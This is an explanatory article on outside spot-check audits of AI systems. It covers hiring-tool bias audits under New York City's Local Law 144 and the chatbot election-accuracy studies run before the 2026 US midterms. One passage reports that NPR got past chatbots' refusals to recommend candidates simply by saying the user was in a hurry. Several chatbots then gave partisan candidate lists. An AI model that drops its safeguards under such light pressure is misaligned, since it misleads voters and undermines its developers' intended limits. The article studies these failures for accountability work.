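# Spot-check audits of AI companies by communities and national bodies, using their own data

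## What a spot-check audit is and why outsiders want one

A spot-check audit is a limited, repeatable test of an AI system that the public already uses. The testers come from outside the company that built the system, and they choose the questions, the timing and the standard for a right answer. For example, a tenants' charity might ask a chatbot two hundred questions about eviction law, have housing lawyers mark the replies, publish the error rate, and repeat the test three months later without warning the company.

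People who study algorithms use the word "audit" for almost any empirical look at one. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more narrowly, as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. A study of bias in a model that the researchers built for the purpose does not count, since nobody has to answer for the result. They also describe four stages that most audits share. The auditor finds a harm to look for, settles on a standard, measures the system, and takes the results to people who can act on them. The charity would find the harm in tenants' complaints, use the housing statute as its standard, measure the system with the two hundred questions, and publish the results in its report.

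Birhane and colleagues use "independent" broadly in that definition, allowing a company's own staff to be auditors so long as they are separate from the engineers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional labels. In a first-party audit, a company tests its own product. A second-party audit comes from a customer or other contractual partner, or from someone the partner hires. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body, such as a regulator reviewing a medical AI tool before sale. Writers disagree about consultants whom the company itself pays, with some calling them second-party and others third-party. It is more useful to ask whether the auditor has a contract with the company. Spot-check auditors have none, unlike embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company under an agreement. Raji and colleagues note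 that by convention the work of charities, journalists and academics does not count as auditing, although such people found many of the best-known failures.

An audit can test a model or a deployed system. A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A deployed system is the product people use, which combines a model with instructions, filters, search tools and settings. Many models are also available through an API, a paid interface that lets software send questions and receive answers. An API makes it easy to send thousands of questions, but it may leave out the consumer app's search tool or filters, so the two can give different answers.

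Settings alone can change an audit's result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99 percent confidence threshold Amazon recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default of 80 percent, and that users were likely to do the same. The ACLU's argument is stronger for an audit of a deployed system, at least where customers keep the default.

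An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal values or weights, and gray-box access falls between the two. Spot checks are nearly always black-box because any member of the public already has that access.

A spot-check audit is small, unannounced and repeated. Its small size keeps it affordable but makes it less precise. If a chatbot gets 20 percent of 200 questions wrong, and the questions are a fair sample of their kind, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 2.5. The 200-question test could still refute an advertised accuracy of 95 percent, but it could not distinguish a 20 percent error rate from a 22 percent one.

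It is just as important that the data set be independent, meaning that the auditor gathered and controls the questions, cases or records in it. A company that supplies the test cases can pick the ones its system handles well, and a company that has seen the auditor's cases can fix only the failures they reveal.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

This kind of audit predates AI. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to measure racial discrimination in their own towns. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required figures. Residents did the interviews themselves because, as a 1951 manual for these community self-surveys explained, "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge."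 In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for much larger tests, in which real people went through the process of looking for a home. The results showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

Researchers later moved from live testers to letters. In a correspondence study, they send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in a detail such as a name that signals race. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer, and found that those with names signaling a Black applicant got markedly fewer callbacks. A few people could now run a test on a scale that once took a national program. Vecchione and colleagues think the change also had a drawback, because the communities that had designed the early surveys mostly dropped out of the work.

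Researchers have also applied the method to software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for 2,184 names that readers tend to associate with a particular race and recorded the ads that Google's ad service placed beside the results. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) recounts that Black-sounding names were far more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record.

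A year later Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning such one-off experiments into a set of research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. Two of these designs recur in later work. One uses "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users, so that the researcher can vary one trait and hold the rest fixed. The other, the noninvasive user audit, asks real volunteers to share what a platform showed them, which is more realistic but gives up experimental control. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, applied the method to housing, its original subject, using sock-puppet profiles of home seekers.

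In 2022, Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and reviewed the evidence on what makes them work. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who examined AI products struggled to get it. They also warned that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company runs on itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards.

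### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial machine-learning systems. Employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have each tool independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and notify applicants that they use it. The employer hires the auditor, who may have no financial stake in the employer or the product. The city's rules specify what the auditor must report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

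The central figure in each report is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so it does not bar an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, provided the employer publishes the ratio on its website.

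The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in the US studied the law's first months by interviewing 17 auditors and other experts. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf et al., 2024) concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. One interviewee described the loophole as "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something."

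The auditors' main problem was getting data. *Code & conduct* (Groves 2024), the policy report from the same project, reports that many employers had no record of applicants' race or sex. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the country is. Some auditors guessed race and gender from names, which the law prohibits. Other companies argued that they could not be biased because they never collected such data. Fines ran from $500 to $1,500 a day, and some clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would impose any. Publishing the results was also risky, because a ratio below 0.8 could support a lawsuit.

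Groves found only about 20 published audits by March 2024, in a city of more than 200,000 employers. This doesn't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers use a covered tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem. Employers have so much freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them that a missing audit doesn't show whether they complied. The interviewees did see some good in the law, which one of them called "the first pancake." They said it gave auditors a standard test and pushed some companies into wider checks on their AI that they might otherwise have skipped.

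For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching company websites for audits, because they knew of no central public register. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500 had posted one. The law allows "test data" when an employer lacks enough records from real use, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their results could not measure how the tool treats anyone. Three quarters of the reports used historical records, but the law lets auditors pool those across employers, so a company could post an audit containing little or none of its own data.

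Just over half of the audits (53 percent) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true share could be higher, because 83 percent of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst cases for each group. If the example above had 20 more applicants of unrecorded sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is an extreme assumption, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

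The reports were also hard to track over time. Some employers and auditors overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a change in the results reflected a change in the tool.

Some of these problems have causes other than letting companies commission their own audits. The weak fines and the loopholes in the definition come from poor drafting, and an outsider would have had even less chance of getting applicants' records. But an outsider could return to the correspondence study and send in matched résumés, which doesn't require the employer's files. Enforcement may also improve. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection under the law, but WilmerHale's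 *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### The case for outside spot checks

The argument for having outsiders test AI systems regularly has five premises, and each is open to doubt.

Companies choose what they test and what they publish. HireVue, which sells automated interviewing tools, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment, with no independent evaluation of its data or models, and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues also cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the firm they inspected paid them. A company's own evaluators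 see far more than any outsider, though. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, judged internal evaluation more mature than external evaluation at the time, but warned that pressure to publish can make firms examine themselves less rigorously. The agency still thought self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient.

General benchmarks, the fixed tests developers use to compare systems, miss local rules, languages and groups. For years the US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested face recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it overlooked that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outside researchers drew attention to the gap in an audit called Gender Shades. Audits under Local Law 144 also have a gap, since they cover race and sex but not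 age or disability. But benchmark makers can add what is missing once somebody points it out, and outsiders have blind spots too. An audit program that follows complaints will tend to neglect people who seldom complain. Raji and colleagues mention research finding that residents of low-income and minority neighborhoods report fewer street problems to city hotlines.

Audit results go out of date because a company can change a deployed system's instructions or swap the underlying model without notice, under the same product name. Groves and Stanford HAI both recommend repeated or continuous audits for similar reasons, and the missing version numbers in New York show that a yearly report may be of little use if it doesn't identify the version tested. Such changes also weaken an auditor's findings, because by the time a charity publishes, the company can say, perhaps correctly, that it has already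 replaced the version the charity tested. Asking the same questions again would settle the matter, but somebody has to fund the second round.

The premise that unpredictable checks deter neglect is the weakest of the five on present evidence. The best evidence comes from other fields. A study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated them cleaner during periods when inspections took place, which suggests that an institution can tidy up for a visit it knows about. Another study found that unannounced visits gave better information about the quality of care in nursing homes, although announced ones could be better at exposing organizational problems. Neither result shows that surprise keeps standards high between visits. Hospital inspectors also have a regulator's backing, whereas a charity auditing an AI company has to rely on publicity. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic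 audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government and other fields, and found that only some audits led to the consequences the auditors wanted, such as a redesign or a recall.

Finally, an auditor can learn much of what matters from outputs alone. Applicants, tenants and voters encounter a system through its outputs, and neither the résumé studies nor Sweeney's ad searches needed inside access. But outputs seldom show why a system produced them. Sweeney's data were consistent both with Google aiming the arrest ads at Black-sounding names and with its system learning from users who clicked on such ads more often after searching for those names. A test also covers only the stage it measures, which Vecchione and colleagues call the "thin slice" problem. They cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of those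 studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, even though substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. Some risks also call for deeper access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving black-box tests of advanced models largely to private evaluators under public oversight, but involving public bodies directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access.

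## Chatbots and voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Voting rules are well suited to spot-check audits because states publish their deadlines and requirements, so outsiders can check a chatbot's answers, and because a voter who acts on a wrong answer may lose the chance to vote. At least six groups tested chatbots on election questions before the midterms of November 3, 2026. Their published failure rates ranged from 0 to 90 percent, largely because they asked different questions and counted failures differently.

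An earlier and much smaller test took place in early 2024. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought together more than 40 people, including state and local election officials, journalists and AI experts. They put 26 questions to five models (GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mixtral) and rated the 130 answers by hand for inaccuracy, incompleteness, bias and harm. They judged just over half of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), the AI Democracy Projects warned that hundreds of small mistakes could frustrate voters until they gave up.

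Some of those ratings required political judgment. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* reports that Claude called the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue" and did not mention that several official reviews had upheld the result. The testers also used APIs instead of the consumer apps, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. The need for political judgment and the reliance on APIs were both difficulties again in 2026.

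### The largest study and the companies' objections

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, collected more than a thousand times as many answers. It commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to question seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. IFPG's founder announced interim results in late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers with nearly 1.6 million citations.

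The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete, the list of popular searches that appears as someone types, and kept the exact wording. The questions covered every candidate in 63 House, Senate and governor's races that two election forecasters had rated "toss-up" or "lean" in July. Topics included who would win, what a candidate stood for, scandals and voting rules. The researchers added questions based on opponents' attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. From September they also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

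Auditors who take their questions from search autocomplete are harder to accuse of inventing trick questions. But autocomplete suggestions may not reflect what people ask chatbots, since people may write longer questions there and follow up on the first reply.

Gardner's announcement does not explain how IFPG decided that an answer was wrong, or which answers a person read. It left the full methodology to a post-election final report, which covers 312,734 answers. Gardner and Chambers (2026), in *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*, say that skilled people did extensive quality control checks. That wording suggests software did the first round of scoring, but neither statement gives the share of answers that people reviewed or how often they overturned a score.

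In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. IFPG judged 5.9 percent serious enough that a voter who relied on them might act too late, turn up on the wrong date or leave out something the rules require. Across all question types, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. The whole study covered 151,872 answers, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so readers can't calculate margins of error for these figures.

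Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of voting questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent, half the headline rate of 13.9 percent. Gardner concluded that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied in an NPR story that covered IFPG's results and a small test of NPR's own. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the story. NPR posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given the liberal and the conservative a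 list of candidates, but none gave the independent a list.

OpenAI said that NPR's test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a reasonable criticism of the test as a measure of ordinary use, but NPR was checking whether the chatbot would keep refusing when pushed. The criticism hardly applies to IFPG's voting questions, which came from common searches and did not steer toward a particular answer.

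Anthropic's objection bears more directly on IFPG's numbers. IFPG did part of its research through an API, and Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. This reply would be more convincing if IFPG published the paired answers, because readers could see whether the web version gave the correct deadlines where the API version had not.

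Anthropic also said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations in one week of September. That figure doesn't include questions about deadlines. Anthropic gave no total number of conversations with it, so the figure doesn't show how many people received such advice.

### Why the published rates differ

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a smaller audit with much fuller documentation. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six developers' free default models in June: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, after consulting current and former election officials, and five leading questions based on disputed claims.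 They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

The researchers compiled reference answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A grader model (an AI model that scores another system's output) then checked each reply for omissions and errors. Seven analysts made the final decisions, and the team rescored a sample of 300 answers to see whether its judgments were consistent. The grader model scored the replies to the leading questions, and analysts checked 5 percent of those scores and found them between 92 and 100 percent accurate.

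The failure rate in ISD's results depends heavily on how failure is defined. In English, 71 percent of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent had the core right but left out something a voter might need, 6 percent relied on old rules or dates, and 6 percent were wrong in some other way. The failure rate is 29 percent if omissions and outdated facts both count, 12 percent if omissions are excluded, and 6 percent if both are excluded. IFPG's 13.9 percent covers outdated and inaccurate answers, so the closest ISD figure is 12 percent. The two rates look compatible, though the questions, services and months differed.

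Auditors also have to decide how to count non-answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots using addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 voter guides, 48 percent named no congressional district, and 22 percent of the rest named the wrong one. The subheading of *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the first figure as "a nearly 48-percent error rate," but that figure counts guides that named no district. Across all the guides, about 41 percent named the right district and about 11 percent named the wrong one.

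The ranking of products also depends on whether an audit counts naming no district as an error. In the Post's test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. A guide with no district is less useful than one with the right district, but safer than one that lists candidates the voter cannot vote for. An auditor should therefore report missing and wrong districts separately, and include a warning with any combined total.

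Forum AI, an evaluation company, put more than 3,100 questions on many news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, which some later coverage rounded up to almost 40 percent. Forum AI also reported the highest failure rate, 90 percent, by combining several tests and counting answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

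A combined figure like that rises quickly with each added criterion. If a third of answers fail each of three unrelated criteria, about 30 percent (two thirds cubed) pass all three and about 70 percent fail at least one. The 36 percent figure is therefore more relevant for comparison with the other audits, though it counts any error in an answer, however minor, and a long answer has more chances to contain one.

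States United, a US democracy group, reported the lowest error rate. In the fall of 2025, it asked ChatGPT and Google AI how to register to vote in six states and when those states' primary and general elections were. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives error rates of 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google AI in that round. The group found no factual errors in 402 responses from a second round in January and February 2026.

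The fall to zero is hard to interpret, partly because the second round used a longer list of questions and only three of the six states. Around February 2, while the test was under way, Google AI also began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses took this form, which has nine words of standard text and leaves hardly any room for a factual error. States United asked Google AI about the change, and the answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search "more monetizable." This is weak evidence of Google's motives, since a chatbot may have no information about why its maker changed a product.

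States United stressed that accurate answers could still be inadequate. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about governor's races, and it mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 percent of all its responses. States United's audit had the lowest published error rate, but it would have had one of the highest on questions about governor's races if it had counted omissions as errors.

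| Audit | Date and products | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | Early 2024; five models by API | 26 voter questions | Raters judged the answer inaccurate | Just over 50% |
| States United, first round | Sept.–Oct. 2025; ChatGPT and Google AI | Registration and election dates; six states | Any checkable claim that was wrong | 8.2% and 6.9% |
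| States United, second round | Jan.–Feb. 2026; ChatGPT and Google AI | Longer list; three states | Any checkable claim that was wrong | 0% |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026; four chatbots | Election questions within a wider news test | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Government | Same | Same | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
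| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026; six free default models, five by API | 15 voter questions for each of ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Same | Same | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published Oct. 2026; six chatbots | Voter guides for addresses in every county | No congressional district named | 48% |
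| Schaul and Duncan | Same | Same | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Oct. 2026; seven services, partly by API | Autocomplete searches on voting rules | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, all questions | Same | All autocomplete searches | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

The table is weak evidence of a trend, even for a single product. ChatGPT's error rate was 8.2 percent in late 2025 and zero in early 2026. In June, 11 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers in ISD's test were inaccurate or incomplete, and in October ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one in ten of IFPG's voting questions. Harder questions are a more likely explanation for the later errors than a decline in ChatGPT, because States United asked mostly about basic procedures, whereas ISD deliberately picked states with changing rules, lawsuits and past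 controversies.

Small changes in a question's wording can also affect audit results. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 answers explained the check. The models would have scored much better on this point of law in an audit that asked only narrow questions.

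Comparisons within one audit, such as between English and Spanish answers, are safer than comparisons between audits. In ISD's test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish, mainly because the Spanish answers left more out. IFPG found that 32 percent of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most of the models in a 2024 test also did worse in Spanish. All three teams found that Spanish speakers got poorer service, but they used different methods, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate of the gap.

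The rates in the table don't show whether voters would have done better without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did include such a comparison. It found that chatbots exposed users to less unchallenged false information than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The finding may not apply to registration deadlines, where the alternative is often a state website with the correct date. An election auditor could check by putting the same questions to an ordinary search engine.

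The number of voters affected is just as uncertain. Wilkins cites a late-October Pew survey in which 8 percent of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information, and Schaul and Duncan cite another in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for that purpose. Part of the difference may come from AI summaries in search results, which many people read without thinking of them as a chatbot.

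### Auditors' politics and disputed answers

Election auditors usually have political views, as do their funders and critics, but these views matter less for some findings than for others. For example, under a temporary law, Arizona voters had five calendar days after Election Day in 2026 to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model in ISD's test except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. Republican and Democratic auditors would have to score that answer the same way.

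The choice of questions leaves more room for bias. IFPG tested attacks on Democratic candidates but not on Republicans. On those questions, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent, while local news rose to 31 percent and partisan outlets reached 8.3 percent. Gardner plausibly attributes the shift to the type of question, but the design can't show whether attacks on Republicans would have had the same effect. This omission doesn't affect the 13.9 percent figure, which came from questions about voting rules.

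ISD's leading questions also lean mostly in one direction, suggesting, for example, that noncitizens vote in large numbers or that voting machines can flip votes. ISD counts a clear refutation as the right response. All six models did well by this standard, refuting 91 percent of the English prompts. But five of the six failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. North Carolina officials threw out a 2018 congressional election because absentee ballots were handled illegally, and one of ISD's prompts about the state refers to the case. A hedged answer on that subject isn't obviously a failure, and an auditor more worried about fraud might have preferred it.

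The reference answer to a legal question can be disputed while courts are still considering the issue. In ISD's test, every model answered, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues marked this as outdated because of a 2025 court ruling. They were right to follow the ruling, but a later court could change the law again. Each reference answer therefore needs a date and a source, so that an answer given in June is not scored against the law as it stands in November.

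The source labels are another weak point. States United sorted the websites that chatbots cited into categories. It listed its own election facts site as an example of a trustworthy nonprofit and put Turning Point USA, a conservative group, among sources "specifically known for misleading election content." Readers who reject those labels have reason to doubt the finding that 7.6 percent of links led to mixed or unreliable sources, but much less reason to doubt the error rates, because States United checked for errors against official state websites.

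Forum AI's 90 percent figure depends more on opinion because it includes bias and choice of sources. The company had experts judge more than 12,500 responses, as one of those experts notes in Anchor Change. Statement's opinion article *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* suggested that the experts might have biases of their own. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A critic who had the answers and marks could point to particular judgments that seemed unfair instead of questioning the experts in general.

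Criticism of chatbots' political answers also comes from the right. In August 2026, Just Facts, a conservative-leaning research group, examined what it called the political falsehoods of leading AI models. Watts Up With That?'s *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), a repost of the study on a climate-skeptic website, ends by urging people to verify a model's output before trusting it. States United gives voters much the same advice. The two groups could still disagree about which answers are false and reject each other's reference answers, especially since Just Facts was concerned with public policy, where political arguments are often about the facts themselves.

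A joint scoring exercise would test that. Suppose two groups with opposing politics separately mark the same 200 answers. Both mark the same 20 wrong, the first group alone marks another 10 wrong, and the second group alone marks another 6 wrong. The first would report an error rate of 15 percent and the second 13 percent. If they published their marks together, readers would see that 10 percent of the answers were marked wrong by both groups and 18 percent by at least one. Readers could also check the 16 disputed answers themselves.

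Politically mixed panels are a simpler version of the same idea. The 2024 raters included Seth Bluestein, a Republican city commissioner in Philadelphia, who told Proof News that chatbots were "not ready for prime time" on important, nuanced election information. Members of a mixed panel can still share blind spots, but their work is harder to dismiss as partisan.

### Reporting rules that would make results comparable

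In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found ChatGPT-4o correct on 78 percent of questions about that year's UK general election, but cautioned that different ways of assessing accuracy yield different results. Auditors can use different definitions of accuracy, but they need to publish enough detail for a reader to apply another.

The most useful rule would replace the single error rate with separate counts of answers that were accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, wrong, or missing. Auditors could separately mark the answers that might cause someone to lose their vote, as IFPG did. Each count should come with the number of answers it is based on. A newspaper could still put one figure in its headline, but the counts would distinguish a chatbot that named no district from one that named the wrong district.

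Auditors should also record the product, the model version where it is visible, the date and location of each question, and whether the tester used an app or an API, was signed in, and had web search turned on. States United could separate Google's written summaries from its lists of links because it had such records. An auditor that uses an API should also put a random sample of its questions to the consumer product and publish both sets of answers. That would have done much to settle the dispute between IFPG and Anthropic.

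Repeating questions matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe the differences between models as indicative rather than exact. Repeating questions over months can also show how answers change. MIT researchers who collected 16 million answers during the 2024 campaign found that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, though they cautioned that the news had not necessarily caused the shift (Fortune, 2025). Keeping the questions fixed lets an auditor rule out changes in wording as the cause of such a shift.

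An auditor should also publish its questions and dated reference answers, say whether a person or a grader model scored each reply, and report how often human checkers disagreed with the first score. Among the 2026 audits, ISD's comes closest to this standard. ISD printed its questions in both languages, explained its scoring categories, and offers the full data to researchers on request. Auditors should name their funders and any ties to the companies they test, as the Post did when it disclosed partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity and noted that Amazon's executive chairman owns the paper.

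Even if all the groups reported their audits completely, they would still have asked different questions. Readers could compare results directly if every group also asked a small shared set of perhaps 30 questions in the same month. The groups would have to replace some of the shared questions each time, because companies respond to the tests they hear about. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after the Post contacted them, and Amazon said it had paused the feature.

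## Repeated tests by fact-checkers and public broadcasters

In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, whereas ISD's election audit had asked each question only once in each language. Staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' trade-press article *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). The charity published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October, the first of a series of reports planned over the next year.

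Full Fact scored the answers on five criteria, which the rules on voter ID can illustrate. A voter in Edinburgh has to show photo ID at the polling station in a UK general election, but not in a Scottish Parliament election. Suppose this voter asks a chatbot, "Do I need ID to vote?" Factuality requires accurate claims, so a flat "yes" would fail if the next election were for the Scottish Parliament. For transparency, the chatbot should cite a good source, such as the Electoral Commission, and state that the answer depends on the election. The answer would fail on timeliness if Parliament changed the list of accepted documents and the chatbot still gave the old one. Consistency means giving materially the same answer next week, or when the voter asks instead, "Can I vote without my passport?" Civic responsibility covers balance and misinformation, so the chatbot should explain the rule without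 endorsing false claims about election fraud.

These criteria overlap. An outdated answer usually fails on both factuality and timeliness, so a total score would count one mistake twice. A chatbot can also score well on consistency by giving the same wrong answer for ten weeks.

Full Fact found that the models answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. The models credited their sources unevenly. In a handful of cases they clearly failed on consistency, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

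The Open Data Institute (ODI) found a similar error about the UK's four nations when it tested models on questions about British public services. A model said a benefit was available in Scotland when it was not. Such errors are easy to miss because a test with a single reference answer for the whole UK would mark the English rule correct, and an auditor in another country might not know that the rules differ.

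In an earlier trial, reported in August, Full Fact asked models about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and the results were worse. Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors in five months, some of them made after it had published its own fact check of the claim. The better results in October are probably due more to the questions than to any progress in the models. The government publishes its rules on voter ID, but there may be few reliable pages about a claim that began to spread yesterday.

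### What daily repetition adds

A chatbot's answers vary partly because the model picks each word at random from a weighted list of likely ones, and partly because its search tool may find different pages. ODI reported extremely high variance in every model it tested.

An audit that asks each question once can estimate an average error rate, but it can't distinguish consistent errors from occasional ones. A chatbot that gets 4 of 20 questions wrong might always fail on those four, or it might fail on every question one time in five. If the questions were asked daily for 70 days, the chatbot in the first case would get the same four wrong all 70 times and the rest never. In the second case, it would get each of the 20 wrong about 14 times. Asking again would help users catch random errors, but it would make a consistent error look more trustworthy.

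Daily questions also show how long a chatbot takes to update its answers after a rule changes. The Reuters Institute collected its 300 answers about the 2024 UK election within two weeks, a period long enough for a snapshot but too short to track many corrections.

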